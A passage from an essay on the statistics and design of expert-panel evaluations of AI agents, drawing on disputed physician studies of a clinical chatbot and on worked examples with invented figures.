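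The first two objections don't apply to the physician panel, which judged private queries without using HealthBench's checklists. The third is accurate but weak, because reviewers often ask for better evidence. A stronger criticism is about how the researchers chose the 100 queries. OpenEvidence said they had not been transparent about this, and UpToDate called the sample "limited" and "non-reproducible". The researchers published their scoring guide and sample questions, but not the full set. Feng and colleagues released all their questions, answers and ratings, so outsiders can check their work more easily.

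OpenEvidence also accused the NYU researchers of hiding a conflict of interest. According to Spichak, the company said that the researchers had asked for access to its system to build a competing product, and that the paper appeared after the company refused. OpenEvidence asked the journal to retract the paper. Eric Oermann, the senior author, replied that the researchers had disclosed their relevant interests and stood by the results. His disclosed consulting for Google is also relevant because Google's Gemini scored highest with the physicians.

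The second study has a more obvious conflict of interest. Palmer (2026) reports in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* that OpenEvidence approached the researchers three days after the NYU paper came out. The company then supplied the questions, recruited and paid the physicians, and collected their ratings. The researchers planned the analysis in advance and ran it without knowing which system was which. This protects against bias in the analysis, but not in the choice of questions or physicians.

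OpenEvidence has not rejected exam scores in general. Kucharski points out that it had earlier advertised a perfect score on the US medical licensing exam. In September 2026 the company announced a score of 100 percent on MedQA, one of the tests it had criticized in June (Bruce, 2026, *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*).

### What could explain the reversal

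Each study used questions from people who had chosen to ask one kind of system, and doctors may use the two kinds differently. Adam Rodman, a physician who was involved in neither study, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups such as a drug dose and a general-purpose model for a second opinion on a difficult case. Oermann told Palmer that NYU's clinicians asked short questions and that the questions put to OpenEvidence were far longer. The difference may be smaller than he suggests, because none of the twenty sample questions that Feng and colleagues print is longer than a sentence.

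The source of the questions can't fully explain the disagreement between the studies, because their results also differed on questions from the same collection, HealthBench. OpenEvidence scored well below the general-purpose models on HealthBench in the NYU study, but Feng and colleagues' physicians preferred it on 187 HealthBench questions, with a lead of 14.1 points on accuracy. The studies used different samples and different model versions.

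How the researchers collected the answers may have mattered a great deal. The NYU team had no API access to OpenEvidence, so they entered each query on its website by hand. Feng and colleagues used the API, partly because copying answers from the website can cut them short or spoil their formatting. Either fault would make an answer seem incomplete or disorganized, a frequent complaint from the NYU clinicians. Wu and colleagues tested some clinical products both ways, and the answers collected by hand scored lower every time. But they ran the two sets of tests on different dates, so product updates may account for some of the gap.

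The two studies also handled formatting differently. Feng and colleagues displayed every answer in the same format. A reviewer suggested that the NYU team match the answers' length or format, but the team declined, arguing that layout affects clarity and that clinicians see it in practice. The NYU ratings therefore cover the product's presentation as well as its content, so a tool with good content and a poor layout would do better in Feng and colleagues' study.

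The studies' different criteria could also explain why their overall verdicts differ. Clarity, OpenEvidence's weakest point, was one of four criteria in the NYU study, but Feng and colleagues did not measure it. They asked about source quality and verifiability, which suit a tool built to retrieve medical literature. The criteria do not explain why the panels disagreed about completeness, which both studies measured.

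The rating format could also have contributed to the disagreement. A rater who scores two answers separately may give both a 4, while one who sees them together has to look for a difference. A long answer may seem cluttered on its own but thorough beside a short one. Neither study tested this, since each used only one format for its physicians.

It is also unclear whether matching by specialty helped OpenEvidence. Specialists should be better at noticing omissions, but neither study had matched and unmatched physicians judge the same answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro led the first study but finished well behind OpenEvidence in the second, either because OpenEvidence improved between February and June or because the method changed.

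### A third panel that judged actions instead of answers

Wu and colleagues avoided several of these problems in how they used experts. Twenty-nine physicians, most of them specialists, rated 4,249 possible actions across 100 cases, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Three physicians rated each action on a nine-point scale from harmful to beneficial, without seeing each other's ratings. An AI grader then checked which of these actions each system had recommended. The physicians never judged a system's answer, so writing style and familiarity with a product could not influence their ratings.

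They also agreed far more than the other panels. For actions that were clearly appropriate or inappropriate, all three ratings fell within a three-point range 95.5 percent of the time. But these raters were judging whether a patient needs a particular test, which is a narrower question than whether a whole answer is good.

The four clinical tools in this study, including OpenEvidence, made potentially severe errors in 2.9 to 5.4 percent of cases, compared with 8.9 to 24.6 percent for the general-purpose models. This supports the verdict of Feng and colleagues' panel, and the researchers in this study did not depend on OpenEvidence for questions or raters. But their measure is narrower, because the grader often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it, and they did not assess citations or clarity. The results are therefore compatible with the NYU panel's finding that OpenEvidence's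 answers were less clear.

### A crossed study

The two physician panels differed in so many ways that no reanalysis can separate the causes of their disagreement. A crossed study, which tests every combination of the main differences, could separate them. The table shows invented results for two of these differences, question source and rating format. Each figure is a clinical tool's win difference against a general-purpose model. When raters score each answer separately, the answer with the higher score counts as the winner.

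| Invented results | Questions from the general-purpose model's users | Questions from the clinical tool's users |
|---|---|---|
| Each answer scored alone | −12 | −2 |
| Answers compared in pairs | +8 | +18 |

Researchers who had only the top-left and bottom-right results would see a reversal of 30 points and could not explain it. With all four results, they can see that comparing answers in pairs adds 20 points and changing the source of the questions adds 10. If the other two results had both been −12, neither change alone would have had any effect, and only the combination would have favoured the clinical tool.

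The full study would add three more comparisons. Researchers would collect each clinical tool's answers through both its website and its API on the same day. They would send each question to a specialist in that field and a physician from another field, and recruit users of each product and people who use neither. The same physician can judge questions from both sources and answers collected both ways, but should use only one rating format, because comparing pairs may change how they score single answers. A third set of questions, such as the specialist consultations that Wu and colleagues used, would favour neither product's users.

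An organization with no stake in the result would choose the questions, collect the answers, and recruit and pay the physicians. Both research groups could agree on the plan beforehand, which would make it harder for either to dismiss the result. The study would show why the panels disagreed, but finding out which panel was right about accuracy would also require checking the answers against evidence.

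### Choosing a small panel

In the invented study, all twelve experts judge the same five questions. If they come from twelve different specialties, most will usually be judging outside their field. The group could recruit all twelve from one specialty, but the result would then apply only to that specialty. It could instead recruit four experts from each of three specialties and give each specialty five questions from its own field. Every expert would then judge familiar material, and each question would still have four raters, so the group could measure agreement.

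The group should also ask the experts which agents they already use, preferably after they vote, so that the question doesn't prompt them to guess which agent produced each output. Suppose seven of the twelve use P at work, and the accuracy votes divide as follows.

| Experts (invented study) | P | Q | Neither | P's win difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven who use P | 20 | 7 | 8 | +37 points |
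| Five who don't | 7 | 11 | 7 | −16 points |
| All twelve | 27 | 18 | 15 | +15 points |

P's lead depends on who was invited. If only three of the twelve had been P users, and each group had voted in the same proportions as it did, Q would have led by about 3 points. P's users may be biased towards a familiar style, or they may have learned to recognize good work that the others miss. The votes don't show which explanation is right, but readers need to know that the lead comes entirely from P's users.

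Experts from one hospital tend to share guidelines, training and software, so their agreement may partly reflect local habits. For this reason, Wu and colleagues had specialists from different institutions review each case. A group recruiting twelve experts could limit each institution to two or three. It could also invite a short list of suitable people and follow up with each, instead of emailing thousands. Experts who are enthusiastic about AI may be more likely to volunteer, and this can skew the panel less if 12 of 20 invited experts take part than if 12 of 1,000 do. Either way, the report should state how many people the group contacted.

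If the group already pays for P or helped build Q, someone else should choose the questions, collect the outputs and invite the experts. An independent statistician brought in at the end can't correct those choices. A group that can't find an outsider could take half the questions from P's users and half from Q's, and report the results for each half separately.

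## How many judgments and raters are enough

In the invented study, experts found P more accurate in 27 of the 45 comparisons with a winner. If coin tosses had decided those comparisons, a split at least this uneven would still occur in almost a quarter of studies. More votes would reduce the effect of chance. The number needed depends on how large a difference the group wants to detect, and on whether the votes come from many experts or from a few who vote repeatedly.

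### The rule for independent votes

Suppose P's true win rate among decisive judgments is ½ + δ, where δ is the preference margin, and the study collects n independent decisive judgments. The observed win rate will differ from the true rate by chance, with a standard error of about 0.5/√n when the true rate is near ½.

By convention, a win rate is significant at the 5 percent level if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from one half. Power is the chance that a study crosses this line when the difference is real. For 90 percent power, the true rate has to lie another 1.282 standard errors beyond the line, because chance pulls the observed rate that far below the true one in only 10 percent of studies. So

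δ = (1.96 + 1.282) × 0.5 / √n

and solving for n gives

n = (1.96 + 1.282)² / 4δ² ≈ 2.63 / δ²

| Margin δ | True win rate | Decisive judgments for 90% power | Comparisons if a quarter end in "neither" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 55% | 1,051 | 1,402 |
| 0.10 | 60% | 263 | 351 |
| 0.20 | 70% | 66 | 88 |
| 0.30 | 80% | 30 | 40 |

Halving the margin between two agents quadruples the number of judgments needed to detect it. The formula slightly overstates this number for large margins, because votes vary less when one agent nearly always wins.

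P's 60 percent win rate on accuracy has a standard error of 7.3 points, so its 95 percent interval runs from about 46 to 74 percent. To have a 90 percent chance of detecting a true win rate of 60 percent, the group would need 263 decisive judgments, or 351 comparisons if a quarter of them end in "neither", as before. With 45 decisive judgments, the chance is about one in four. P would have to win at least 30 of the 45, or 67 percent, to reach significance, so if its true rate is 60 percent, any significant result in its favor would exaggerate its lead.

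### How large the margins are in practice

In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee applied this rule to the 34 Chatbot Arena pairs with at least 200 decisive votes. For half of them, about 26 votes or fewer would be enough to detect the difference. But six pairs, or 17.6 percent, had margins of 0.10 or less. The median margin among these six was 0.072, which takes 506 votes to detect.

Lee notes that pairs with a clear winner tended to attract more votes, so close contests may be more common than this suggests. On BigCodeArena, where voters can run the programs the models write, 27 of 66 pairs (41 percent) had margins of 0.10 or less. The margin between two good research agents could easily be that small.

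Lee suggests estimating the margin with a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive judgments. In Lee's example, one model wins 56 percent of 50 judgments, so the margin is 0.06 and the full study needs about 731 judgments. That estimate is rough, though, because the 95 percent interval for the win rate runs from 42 to 70 percent. If the true rate is 70 percent, 66 judgments are enough, and if it is 50 percent, there is no difference to find. Lee did find a correlation of 0.93 between margins after 50 votes and final margins, but the pairs ranged from near ties to very uneven contests. A pilot can separate near ties from uneven contests, but it can't reliably distinguish a margin of 0.06 from one of 0.10.

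The group can instead set the margin beforehand, at the smallest lead that would make it choose P. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, distinguishes these two uses of the formula. It gives a sample size for planning when the margin is chosen beforehand, but with the observed margin it only describes how well a study of that size can detect such a difference. For example, two models differed by 0.46 percentage points on a test of 10,042 questions, with a p-value of 0.049. The test had only about half the questions needed for 80 percent power at that gap, so if the true gap is that size, a repeat of the test has about an even chance of reaching significance.

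### Whether better prompts can save votes

Lee proved that concentrating votes on prompts that separate the agents well can't reduce the number of votes needed by much when all types of prompt are about equally informative. In that case, no way of dividing the votes does substantially better than sampling each type in its usual proportion.

Lee also tested a two-stage method, which collects a few votes on every type of prompt, then collects the rest on the types with the largest margins. When Lee replayed recorded Arena votes, the method did not improve power on average and sometimes reduced it, because the first-stage votes were too noisy. On MT-Bench, a curated set of test questions, it raised average power only from 6.7 to 8.1 percent. The method also changes what the study measures, because a lead on the prompts that separate P and Q most may not hold for the mix of questions users send.

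Lee recommends curated questions for groups that can collect only a few votes, because preferences varied less from prompt to prompt on MT-Bench than on Arena. The evidence that curated questions reduce the number of votes needed is mixed. With equal numbers of votes, differences were easier to detect on MT-Bench, but in Lee's table of margins, MT-Bench has a smaller median than Arena (0.285 against 0.321) and a slightly larger share of close pairs.

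### Why a null result is not a tie

P's lead on accuracy is not statistically significant, but the agents may still differ in accuracy. The interval for P's win rate, 46 to 74 percent, is compatible both with no difference and with P winning almost three times as often as Q. Lee warns that inconclusive studies are often too small, and Kotawala makes the same point about leaderboards.

To claim that the agents are practically equal, the group would have to define "equal" in advance, for example as a win rate between 45 and 55 percent, and then show that the whole interval lies inside that range. Even if the votes split evenly, this would take about 385 independent decisive judgments. Showing that two agents are about the same can require more votes than showing that one is better.

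### Several votes from the same expert

The numbers so far apply only if every vote is independent, which Lee describes as the best case. Lee checked whether votes on the same prompt were related and found almost no effect, because nearly every prompt appeared only once for each pair of models. The check did not cover repeated votes by the same person. In the invented study, each of the twelve experts votes five times on each criterion, and an expert who likes short reports may vote every time for the agent that writes them.

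Statisticians call each expert's votes a cluster. The intracluster correlation, ρ, is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between clusters. If ρ is 0, an expert's fifth vote is as informative as the first. If ρ is 1, each expert always votes the same way, and five votes are worth no more than one. *Statistical Considerations for the Design and Analysis of Pragmatic Trials* gives the factor by which the sample has to grow, called the design effect:

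D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of observations in each cluster. With five votes per expert and ρ = 0.3, D is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2. The 351 comparisons become about 770, which would take about 155 experts answering five questions each. Feng and colleagues' panel of 149 physicians was about that large.

The value 0.3 is an assumption. According to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, most intracluster correlations are between 0 and 0.20, though the range is very wide. Those figures describe groups of different people, such as students in one seminar, but votes by one person may be more alike.

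Even a small correlation between a rater's votes matters when each rater votes many times. In an example from *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials*, a correlation of 0.01 increases the standard error by about 4 percent with 10 observations per cluster, but by 41 percent with 100.

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports a small study in which seven students of English and psychology read 60 pairs of AI-written short stories and answered six forced-choice questions about each pair. In one set of 20 pairs, they preferred GPT-5's story to GPT-4o's in 60 percent of 140 votes. If the votes were independent, the 95 percent interval would be about 52 to 68 percent, and the lead would be significant. The researchers used a model that accounts for clustering by reader and by story pair, which gave an interval of 43 to 78 percent. This interval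 includes 50 percent, so the lead is not significant. It is about as wide as the interval from 32 independent votes.

The readers' tastes differed a lot. Across all 60 pairs, one reader chose the newer type of model, which is trained to reason before answering, 37 percent of the time, and another chose it 80 percent of the time. Even so, the study's typical variance estimates imply a correlation of only about 0.10 between two votes by the same reader. That estimate is very uncertain because the study had only seven readers.

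Ignoring who gave each rating can also make differences look more statistically significant in larger datasets. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) resampled real safety and toxicity ratings to simulate comparisons between two models, one of which was deliberately worse. In a simulated study with 5,000 ratings, based on conversations that 123 people had all rated, the difference in accuracy had a p-value of 0.019 when the analysis ignored who gave each rating and 0.045 when it kept track of the raters. On a set of social media comments, keeping track of raters increased the smallest number of ratings that gave a significant result from 500 to 2,500.

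### Testing three criteria at once

The clearest result in the invented study is on transparency, where Q got 36 votes and P got 14. If the votes were independent, the p-value would be about 0.003. The result weakens as the correlation between an expert's votes increases, as the table shows.

| Correlation ρ | Design effect | Comparisons to confirm a 60% win rate | p-value for transparency (invented study) |
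|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 351 | 0.003 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | about 490 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | about 630 | 0.02 |
| 0.3 | 2.2 | about 770 | 0.04 |

With ρ = 0.3, the p-value for transparency is 0.04, still below 0.05, but the group also tested accuracy and experience. If there were no real differences and the three tests were independent, at least one would come out significant in 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 percent, of studies. The simplest adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. This gives 0.05 / 3 = 0.017, so the transparency result is no longer significant.

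Holm's method doesn't help here, since the smallest p-value still has to be below 0.017. It is less strict only about the other criteria, testing the second-smallest p-value against 0.05 / 2 and the largest against 0.05.

The transparency result therefore holds after the correction only if the correlation ρ is below about 0.15. The group doesn't know ρ, and twelve experts are too few to estimate it precisely enough to tell whether it is below that value.

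The correction also increases the number of judgments a study needs. Confirming a 60 percent win rate takes 338 independent decisive judgments at a threshold of 0.017, compared with 263 at 0.05. The group can avoid this increase by naming one main criterion before anyone votes and treating the other two as exploratory. If it had named transparency, it could have used the 0.05 threshold, but it can't choose transparency after seeing that it has the smallest p-value.

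The story study's researchers acknowledge that they did not correct for testing multiple questions. Five of the study's 18 intervals exclude 50 percent. If there were no differences, about one would do so by chance. Two of the five have lower limits of only 50.1 and 51.2 percent, so they would probably include 50 percent after a correction.

### Counting experts instead of votes

The group can avoid guessing ρ by giving each expert a single vote. The vote goes to whichever of P and Q the expert chose more often across the five questions, and the group leaves out experts who chose them equally often. It then uses a sign test to calculate how often coin tosses would give a split at least as uneven as the experts' split.

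If seven of eight experts favour one agent, the calculation is

p = 2 × (8 + 1) / 2⁸ = 0.07

If seven of eight experts prefer the same agent, the result isn't statistically significant, because p = 2 × (8 + 1)/256 = 0.07. Of the 256 possible outcomes, eight have exactly one expert disagreeing and one has none, and the factor of 2 allows for either agent to win. If ten of twelve experts agree, p = 0.04, which is significant for one criterion but not after correcting for three.

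| Experts with a preference | Must agree for p < 0.05 | Must agree after correcting for three criteria |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Not possible | Not possible |
| 6 | 6 | Not possible |
| 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 12 | 10 | 11 |
| 20 | 15 | 16 |

*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) reports a real result of this size. Eight sleep-medicine professionals used an AI system that marks brief disturbances in sleep recordings, and seven said they would adopt it with minor changes or none. The exact 95 percent confidence interval for that share runs from 47 to almost 100 percent, so the result is encouraging but compatible with about half of such professionals turning the system down.

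The totals in the invented study don't show how a sign test would come out. All twelve experts could have favoured Q on transparency, each choosing it three times and P once or twice. But six experts could also have chosen Q on all five questions, for 30 votes, while the other six favoured P by 14 votes to 6 and answered "neither" ten times. In both cases the totals are 36 to 14, but the second panel is evenly divided. Readers can tell the difference only if the group publishes each expert's votes.

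A sign test has little power because it leaves out how strongly each specialist leans. If 75 percent of all specialists favoured Q, a panel of twelve would produce the required ten votes for Q only 39 percent of the time. If 90 percent favoured Q, the panel would produce them 89 percent of the time.

### More questions or more experts

Giving the same experts more questions is usually easier than finding new experts. But once the researchers have a good estimate of what these twelve prefer, more questions add little information about what other specialists prefer. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* explains that when observations within clusters are highly correlated, the effective sample size approaches the number of clusters. Here, each expert is a cluster. With an intra-cluster correlation (ρ) of 0.3, twelve experts can never provide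 more information than 12 / 0.3 = 40 independent comparisons, however many questions they answer.

Adding experts doesn't make up for having too few questions either. In the invented study, all twelve experts read the same five pairs of reports. If P had a bad run on one question, they all saw the same bad report. A thousand experts could establish precisely which agent did better on those five questions without showing which does better in general.

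Both limits appear in one formula. If E experts judge Q different questions in N comparisons, the effective number of independent comparisons is given by

1 / n_eff = ρ_E / E + ρ_Q / Q + (1 − ρ_E − ρ_Q) / N

where ρ_E is the share of the variance that comes from differences between experts and ρ_Q is the share that comes from differences between questions. The table assumes values of 0.3 and 0.1.

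| Invented design | Comparisons | Effective comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 12 experts, the same 5 questions | 60 | 18 |
| 12 experts, 5 different questions each | 60 | 27 |
| 12 experts, the same 50 questions | 600 | 36 |
| 120 experts, the same 5 questions | 600 | 43 |
| 60 experts, the same 10 questions | 600 | 63 |
| 120 experts, 5 different questions each | 600 | 273 |

The easiest improvement is to give each expert different questions, which raises the effective number of judgments from 18 to 27 without any extra votes. But the agents then have to produce more reports, and the group can no longer measure whether experts agree on the same outputs. A compromise is to have every expert judge one shared question and four of their own.

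Studies of other rating tasks reached different conclusions about whether to use a fixed number of ratings to cover more items or to rate each item more times. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), rating each document once produced more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. In the simulations in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), more ratings per item worked better when the researchers measured the average error, but more items worked better when they counted how many items each model won, which is closer to what a preference study does.

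In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation*, the ranking of speech systems became stable at about 100 to 200 raters. With 200 raters, adding sentences mostly narrowed the uncertainty in the scores and did little to stabilize the ranking. A panel of twelve is far smaller, so recruiting more experts may matter more for it than these studies suggest.

Where no simple formula fits, researchers can simulate the planned study. They assume a plausible difference, generate votes for raters with varying tastes, run the intended analysis and repeat this hundreds of times. *A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription* (2026) used this method to plan a comparison of 24 systems in which each participant would judge 30 pairs. It defined power as the chance of recovering the correct ranking, and estimated it at 87 percent with 60 participants and 92 percent with 80. The study set a minimum of 80 participants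 and aimed for about 100. The simulation also gave the sample size in participants, which is harder to get wrong than a count of the 2,400 judgments that 80 people would make.

### When 63 percent is not enough

A seemingly clear majority can be weak evidence, as a study from August 2026 shows. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent called Faraday, trained to reproduce figures from scientific papers. An AI judge scored its attempts using a checklist written for each task. To test whether this judge matched human opinion better than a simpler AI judge, the researchers had 19 people with a PhD or working towards one rank six attempts at a task from best to worst. They collected 76 rankings on ten tasks, then looked at the pairs of attempts on which the two judges disagreed.

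The participants sided with the checklist judge on 63 percent of these disputed pairs, but the p-value was 0.109. Confirming a true rate of 63 percent with 90 percent power would take about 156 independent judgments. Each ranking of six attempts contains 15 pairs, so 76 rankings could easily supply more than 156 disputed pairs. However, those pairs are not independent, because a participant who values tidy code may prefer the same kind of attempt in every pair. The pairs also come from only ten tasks, which the researchers chose because the judges disagreed about them.

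The analysis accounted for similarities among rankings within each task but not among rankings by the same participant, so the evidence may be even weaker than 0.109 suggests. The study doesn't establish that the judge "reliably captures human taste", as claimed in the paper's heading for this result. It also doesn't establish that the two judges are equally good.

The same researchers got a much clearer answer when the difference was large. Eleven participants made 41 rankings of attempts by Faraday, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, placing Faraday above Claude in 80 percent and above GPT-5.5 in 88 percent. Falck and colleagues treated the rankings as independent, which they were not, but the lead over Claude would still be significant (p ≈ 0.004) even with a correlation of 0.3 between one person's rankings. However, the study used only cases where the checklist judge had already scored Faraday's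 attempt well above both rivals', so it doesn't show that people prefer Faraday in general.

Cost is one reason such studies are small. Falck and colleagues paid £150 for each ranking, so the 117 rankings in the two studies cost at least £17,550.

### What a small panel does well

A group that can recruit only twelve experts can still learn a lot if it asks questions that don't depend on a precise win rate, such as whether an agent ever makes a serious error. If an expert finds that P recommended a dangerous drug dose, and a second source confirms that the dose is dangerous, the group doesn't need a significance test to know that P can make such an error. It doesn't know how often this happens, but one confirmed case may be enough to reject P or to require a human check.

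Such errors are easier to catch when several experts read each report. If each expert has a 30 percent chance of noticing an error, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of twelve notices it is about 99 percent.

Finding no serious errors in a few reports is weak evidence that an agent rarely makes them. If an agent makes a serious error in a share r of its reports, the chance of seeing none in n reports is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when r is about 3/n. So when no serious errors appear in n reports, the upper 95 percent confidence limit for the error rate is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes its use for side effects that did not appear in drug trials.

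If P wrote 60 different reports and none contained a serious error, its true error rate could still be as high as 5 percent. The group would need 300 such reports to lower that limit to 1 percent. But in the invented study, P wrote only five reports, and twelve experts read each one. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule behind these figures for samples above 30. An exact calculation for five reports gives a limit of 45 percent, even if all sixty expert judgments find no serious error.

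The limit also holds only if readers notice every error. If they notice only half, the limit for 60 reports rises from 5 to 10 percent.

Small panels are also useful for explaining preferences. The students who compared short stories left 112 comments, which suggest that they often noticed the same features but valued them differently, with some putting clear storytelling first and others emotional immediacy. A win rate near 50 percent would not have shown this. Falck and colleagues asked scientists to comment on Faraday's attempts to reproduce figures from four of their papers. The scientists praised some of its methods, but one thought it had probably chosen too easy a problem, and another found "unnecessarily convoluted code". A developer can look into both complaints without knowing how many other scientists would share them.

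A few experts are also enough to test the wording of a question. If the group rewrites the question, it should report the votes from before and after the change separately, because the raters were answering different questions.

A small panel can detect a very large difference. Kraft and colleagues had only eight participants, but each marked sleep disturbances over about twelve hours of recordings, and those working with the AI did significantly better than those working without it, measured against the clinical standard used to train the system. A panel of twelve experts would probably recognize an agent that nine in ten specialists prefer. If the panel doesn't find a clear winner, the group can report the smallest difference the panel was likely to detect, along with the interval and each expert's votes. With 45 decisive votes on accuracy, the smallest true win rate it was likely to detect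 is about 74 percent, even if every vote was independent.

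## Checking preferences against facts and behaviour before reporting them

Votes show what raters thought of the outputs. Readers of a report on the invented study will also want to know whether P's claims are true, whether specialists do better work with P, and whether specialists will keep using it. The group can check each of these separately.

| Check | What someone records | Conclusion it can overturn |
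|---|---|---|
| Facts | Whether a sample of each agent's claims is correct | P is more accurate |
| Task success | Whether people who use each agent reach the right result | P helps specialists do better work |
| Later behaviour | Which agent people go on using, and whether they act on its output | Specialists will use P |

If P makes more errors than Q, the group can't call P more accurate, but the experts may still have found it easier to read.

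### Checking the facts

People often miss errors when they compare answers. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes a test in which researchers planted one to three wrong names, numbers or dates in one answer of each pair and tried to leave its style unchanged. Annotators called a tie in 18 percent of their judgments. In the rest, they chose the more accurate answer about 77 percent of the time.

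Random mistakes make a lead look smaller but don't reverse it. Suppose the experts in the invented study are right 77 percent of the time, whichever agent is more accurate. If P is truly more accurate in a share t of the decisive comparisons, its expected win rate is

0.77t + 0.23(1 − t)

P's observed 60 percent would then correspond to a true share of about 69 percent. The wrong agent can win the vote only if the mistakes favour it, for example because P sounds more confident or because Q's links make its errors easier to find. Collecting more votes doesn't remove such a bias. Elhassan and colleagues make the same point about safety, noting that more votes can make a preference ranking more certain but don't turn it into a safety ranking.

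The person who checks the facts should therefore not be one of the voters, and should not know which agent wrote which report. This is manageable in the invented study because the two agents wrote only ten reports in total. Suppose a pharmacist draws 20 claims at random from each report, looks for evidence without relying on the agents' citations, and finds 11 errors in P's 100 claims and 9 in Q's. The difference could easily be chance, so the check doesn't show that Q is more accurate, but it doesn't support the voters' preference for P on accuracy either.

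A random sample can miss a serious dosing error, so the pharmacist should also check every claim a doctor would act on and report those results separately. Answers to hard questions need especially careful checking. In Elhassan and colleagues' data, clinicians gave failing accuracy scores in 39 percent of ratings on longer case descriptions, compared with 24 percent on shorter ones. To catch omissions, the pharmacist should also write a checklist for each question before seeing the reports.

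### Measuring task success

An accurate report may not help if its reader overlooks the important part. Researchers measure task success by giving people a job to do with the agent and scoring the result. *MAESTRO* (2026), a study of agents that help people make bookings, gave each task one correct solution. The researchers recorded whether the final booking matched that solution, how many requirements it failed to meet, and how long the booking took. Participants separately ranked the versions of the agent they had used.

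To compare P and Q, the group could write patient cases, randomly assign each specialist to one agent per case, and score the treatment plans against a reference agreed on by other specialists. To have a 90 percent chance of detecting a rise in correct plans from 70 to 80 percent, the group would need about 390 independent plans for each agent, far more than a panel of twelve could easily produce. A smaller trial could still reveal a serious problem, such as specialists repeatedly missing a warning on the last page of P's reports.

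Asking people how well they did is a poor substitute for measuring their performance. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people played a board game with or without an AI's help, and their ratings of their own success correlated only moderately with their scores (0.41). The timing of the measurement also matters. Players with AI help finished the assisted round with about 27 discs, compared with 22 for players without it, but had no reliable advantage when they later played alone.

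User satisfaction is also a weak guide to task progress. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026) examined 5,000 user-rated conversations in which an assistant guided people through recipes and home repairs. Ratings were highest among people who finished the task, but ratings correlated only weakly with progress (0.26). Three annotators read the transcripts and tried to rate them as the user would. Their ratings agreed well with each other's (0.70) but not with the users' (0.24). In the invented study, readers also cast the votes on experience, so those votes may not match users' ratings.

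Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, measured accuracy, approval and task success for GPT-5.4-mini assistants given different instructions. One was told to put accuracy before agreement. When a simulated user repeatedly pushed a wrong answer, this assistant ended up correct 81.9 percent of the time, compared with 59.6 percent for the model without special instructions. But people who discussed political and social questions with it were less satisfied (3.76 against 4.41 out of 5) and trusted it less. A separate group used the assistants for feedback on two emails, and the quality of their final drafts did not differ detectably between assistants.

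In an approval vote, users would therefore have rejected the version that was best at sticking to true answers, and a test of email writing would have shown no difference between the versions. However, the accuracy scores and the ratings came from different tasks. The raters were discussing opinions, such as whether a four-day week should be standard, so they were not choosing false answers over true ones. They may have disliked the assistant's tone rather than its disagreement.

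### What people say and what they choose

A stated preference is what people say they want, such as in a survey or written instructions, while a revealed preference is what their choices show. For example, an expert might state a preference by saying that accuracy matters most and reveal one by opening Q every morning. A side-by-side vote on experience is closer to a revealed preference because the expert chooses between two real outputs, although the choice has no consequences. A vote on accuracy is a judgment about facts rather than a preference.

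Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, compared people's choices with their explanations. Fifty people who handle email at work each saw 15 pairs of situations and chose the one where they would rather have AI draft the reply. The situations, 16 in all, varied in urgency, the effort needed to reply, the importance of the sender and whether the request was routine. Afterwards, participants ranked these four factors by importance.

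On average, participants ranked urgency first, but urgency had almost no correlation with how often they chose a situation, while effort had a correlation of 0.597. The researchers then tried to predict the 750 choices with simple weights. Weights based on the participants' rankings were right 57.7 percent of the time, equal weights 58.9 percent, and weights based on their choices 61.3 percent.

Lai and colleagues overstate this result when they call it a complete inversion of preferences. Participants themselves ranked effort (average rank 2.18) close behind urgency (2.06), so they hardly dismissed effort. The correlations rest on only 16 situations, so urgency could still have a moderate effect. The weights based on choices also seem to have been tested on the same choices they came from, which gave them an advantage.

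The result is a reason to trust the votes in side-by-side studies more than the explanations voters give. If the group wants to know how much transparency matters to its experts, an overall vote is therefore a better guide than a ranking of the criteria. But participants in Lai and colleagues' study chose between descriptions and never saw a draft, so the study doesn't show how well people judge finished outputs.

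In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) tested whether an AI agent predicts a person's choices better from their earlier choices or from their written instructions. The 267 participants chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an agent that would choose for them. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 received a participant's choices and another received the instructions. Both then predicted the same person's choices in 13 new pairs. Participants had money at stake throughout.

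| What the agent knew about the person | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Written instructions | 71% |
| 13 past choices | 74% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from those choices | 73% |

Two past choices from the more informative questions were enough to match the written instructions. The last row suggests that words can convey these preferences, but that people have trouble finding the right words. But the average advantage of choices was small, and instructions worked better for 28 percent of participants.

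Participants also had to pick which of the two agents would act for them. Among those for whom one agent did better, 56 percent picked it, which is not significantly different from guessing. This is the part of the experiment closest to choosing between P and Q, and it shows that people can choose an agent without knowing which one serves them better. But the participants picked before seeing any of the agents' decisions, while experts who compare two reports can see the work. Lottery choices are also a matter of taste, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether experts can recognize a correct answer.

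### What people do afterwards

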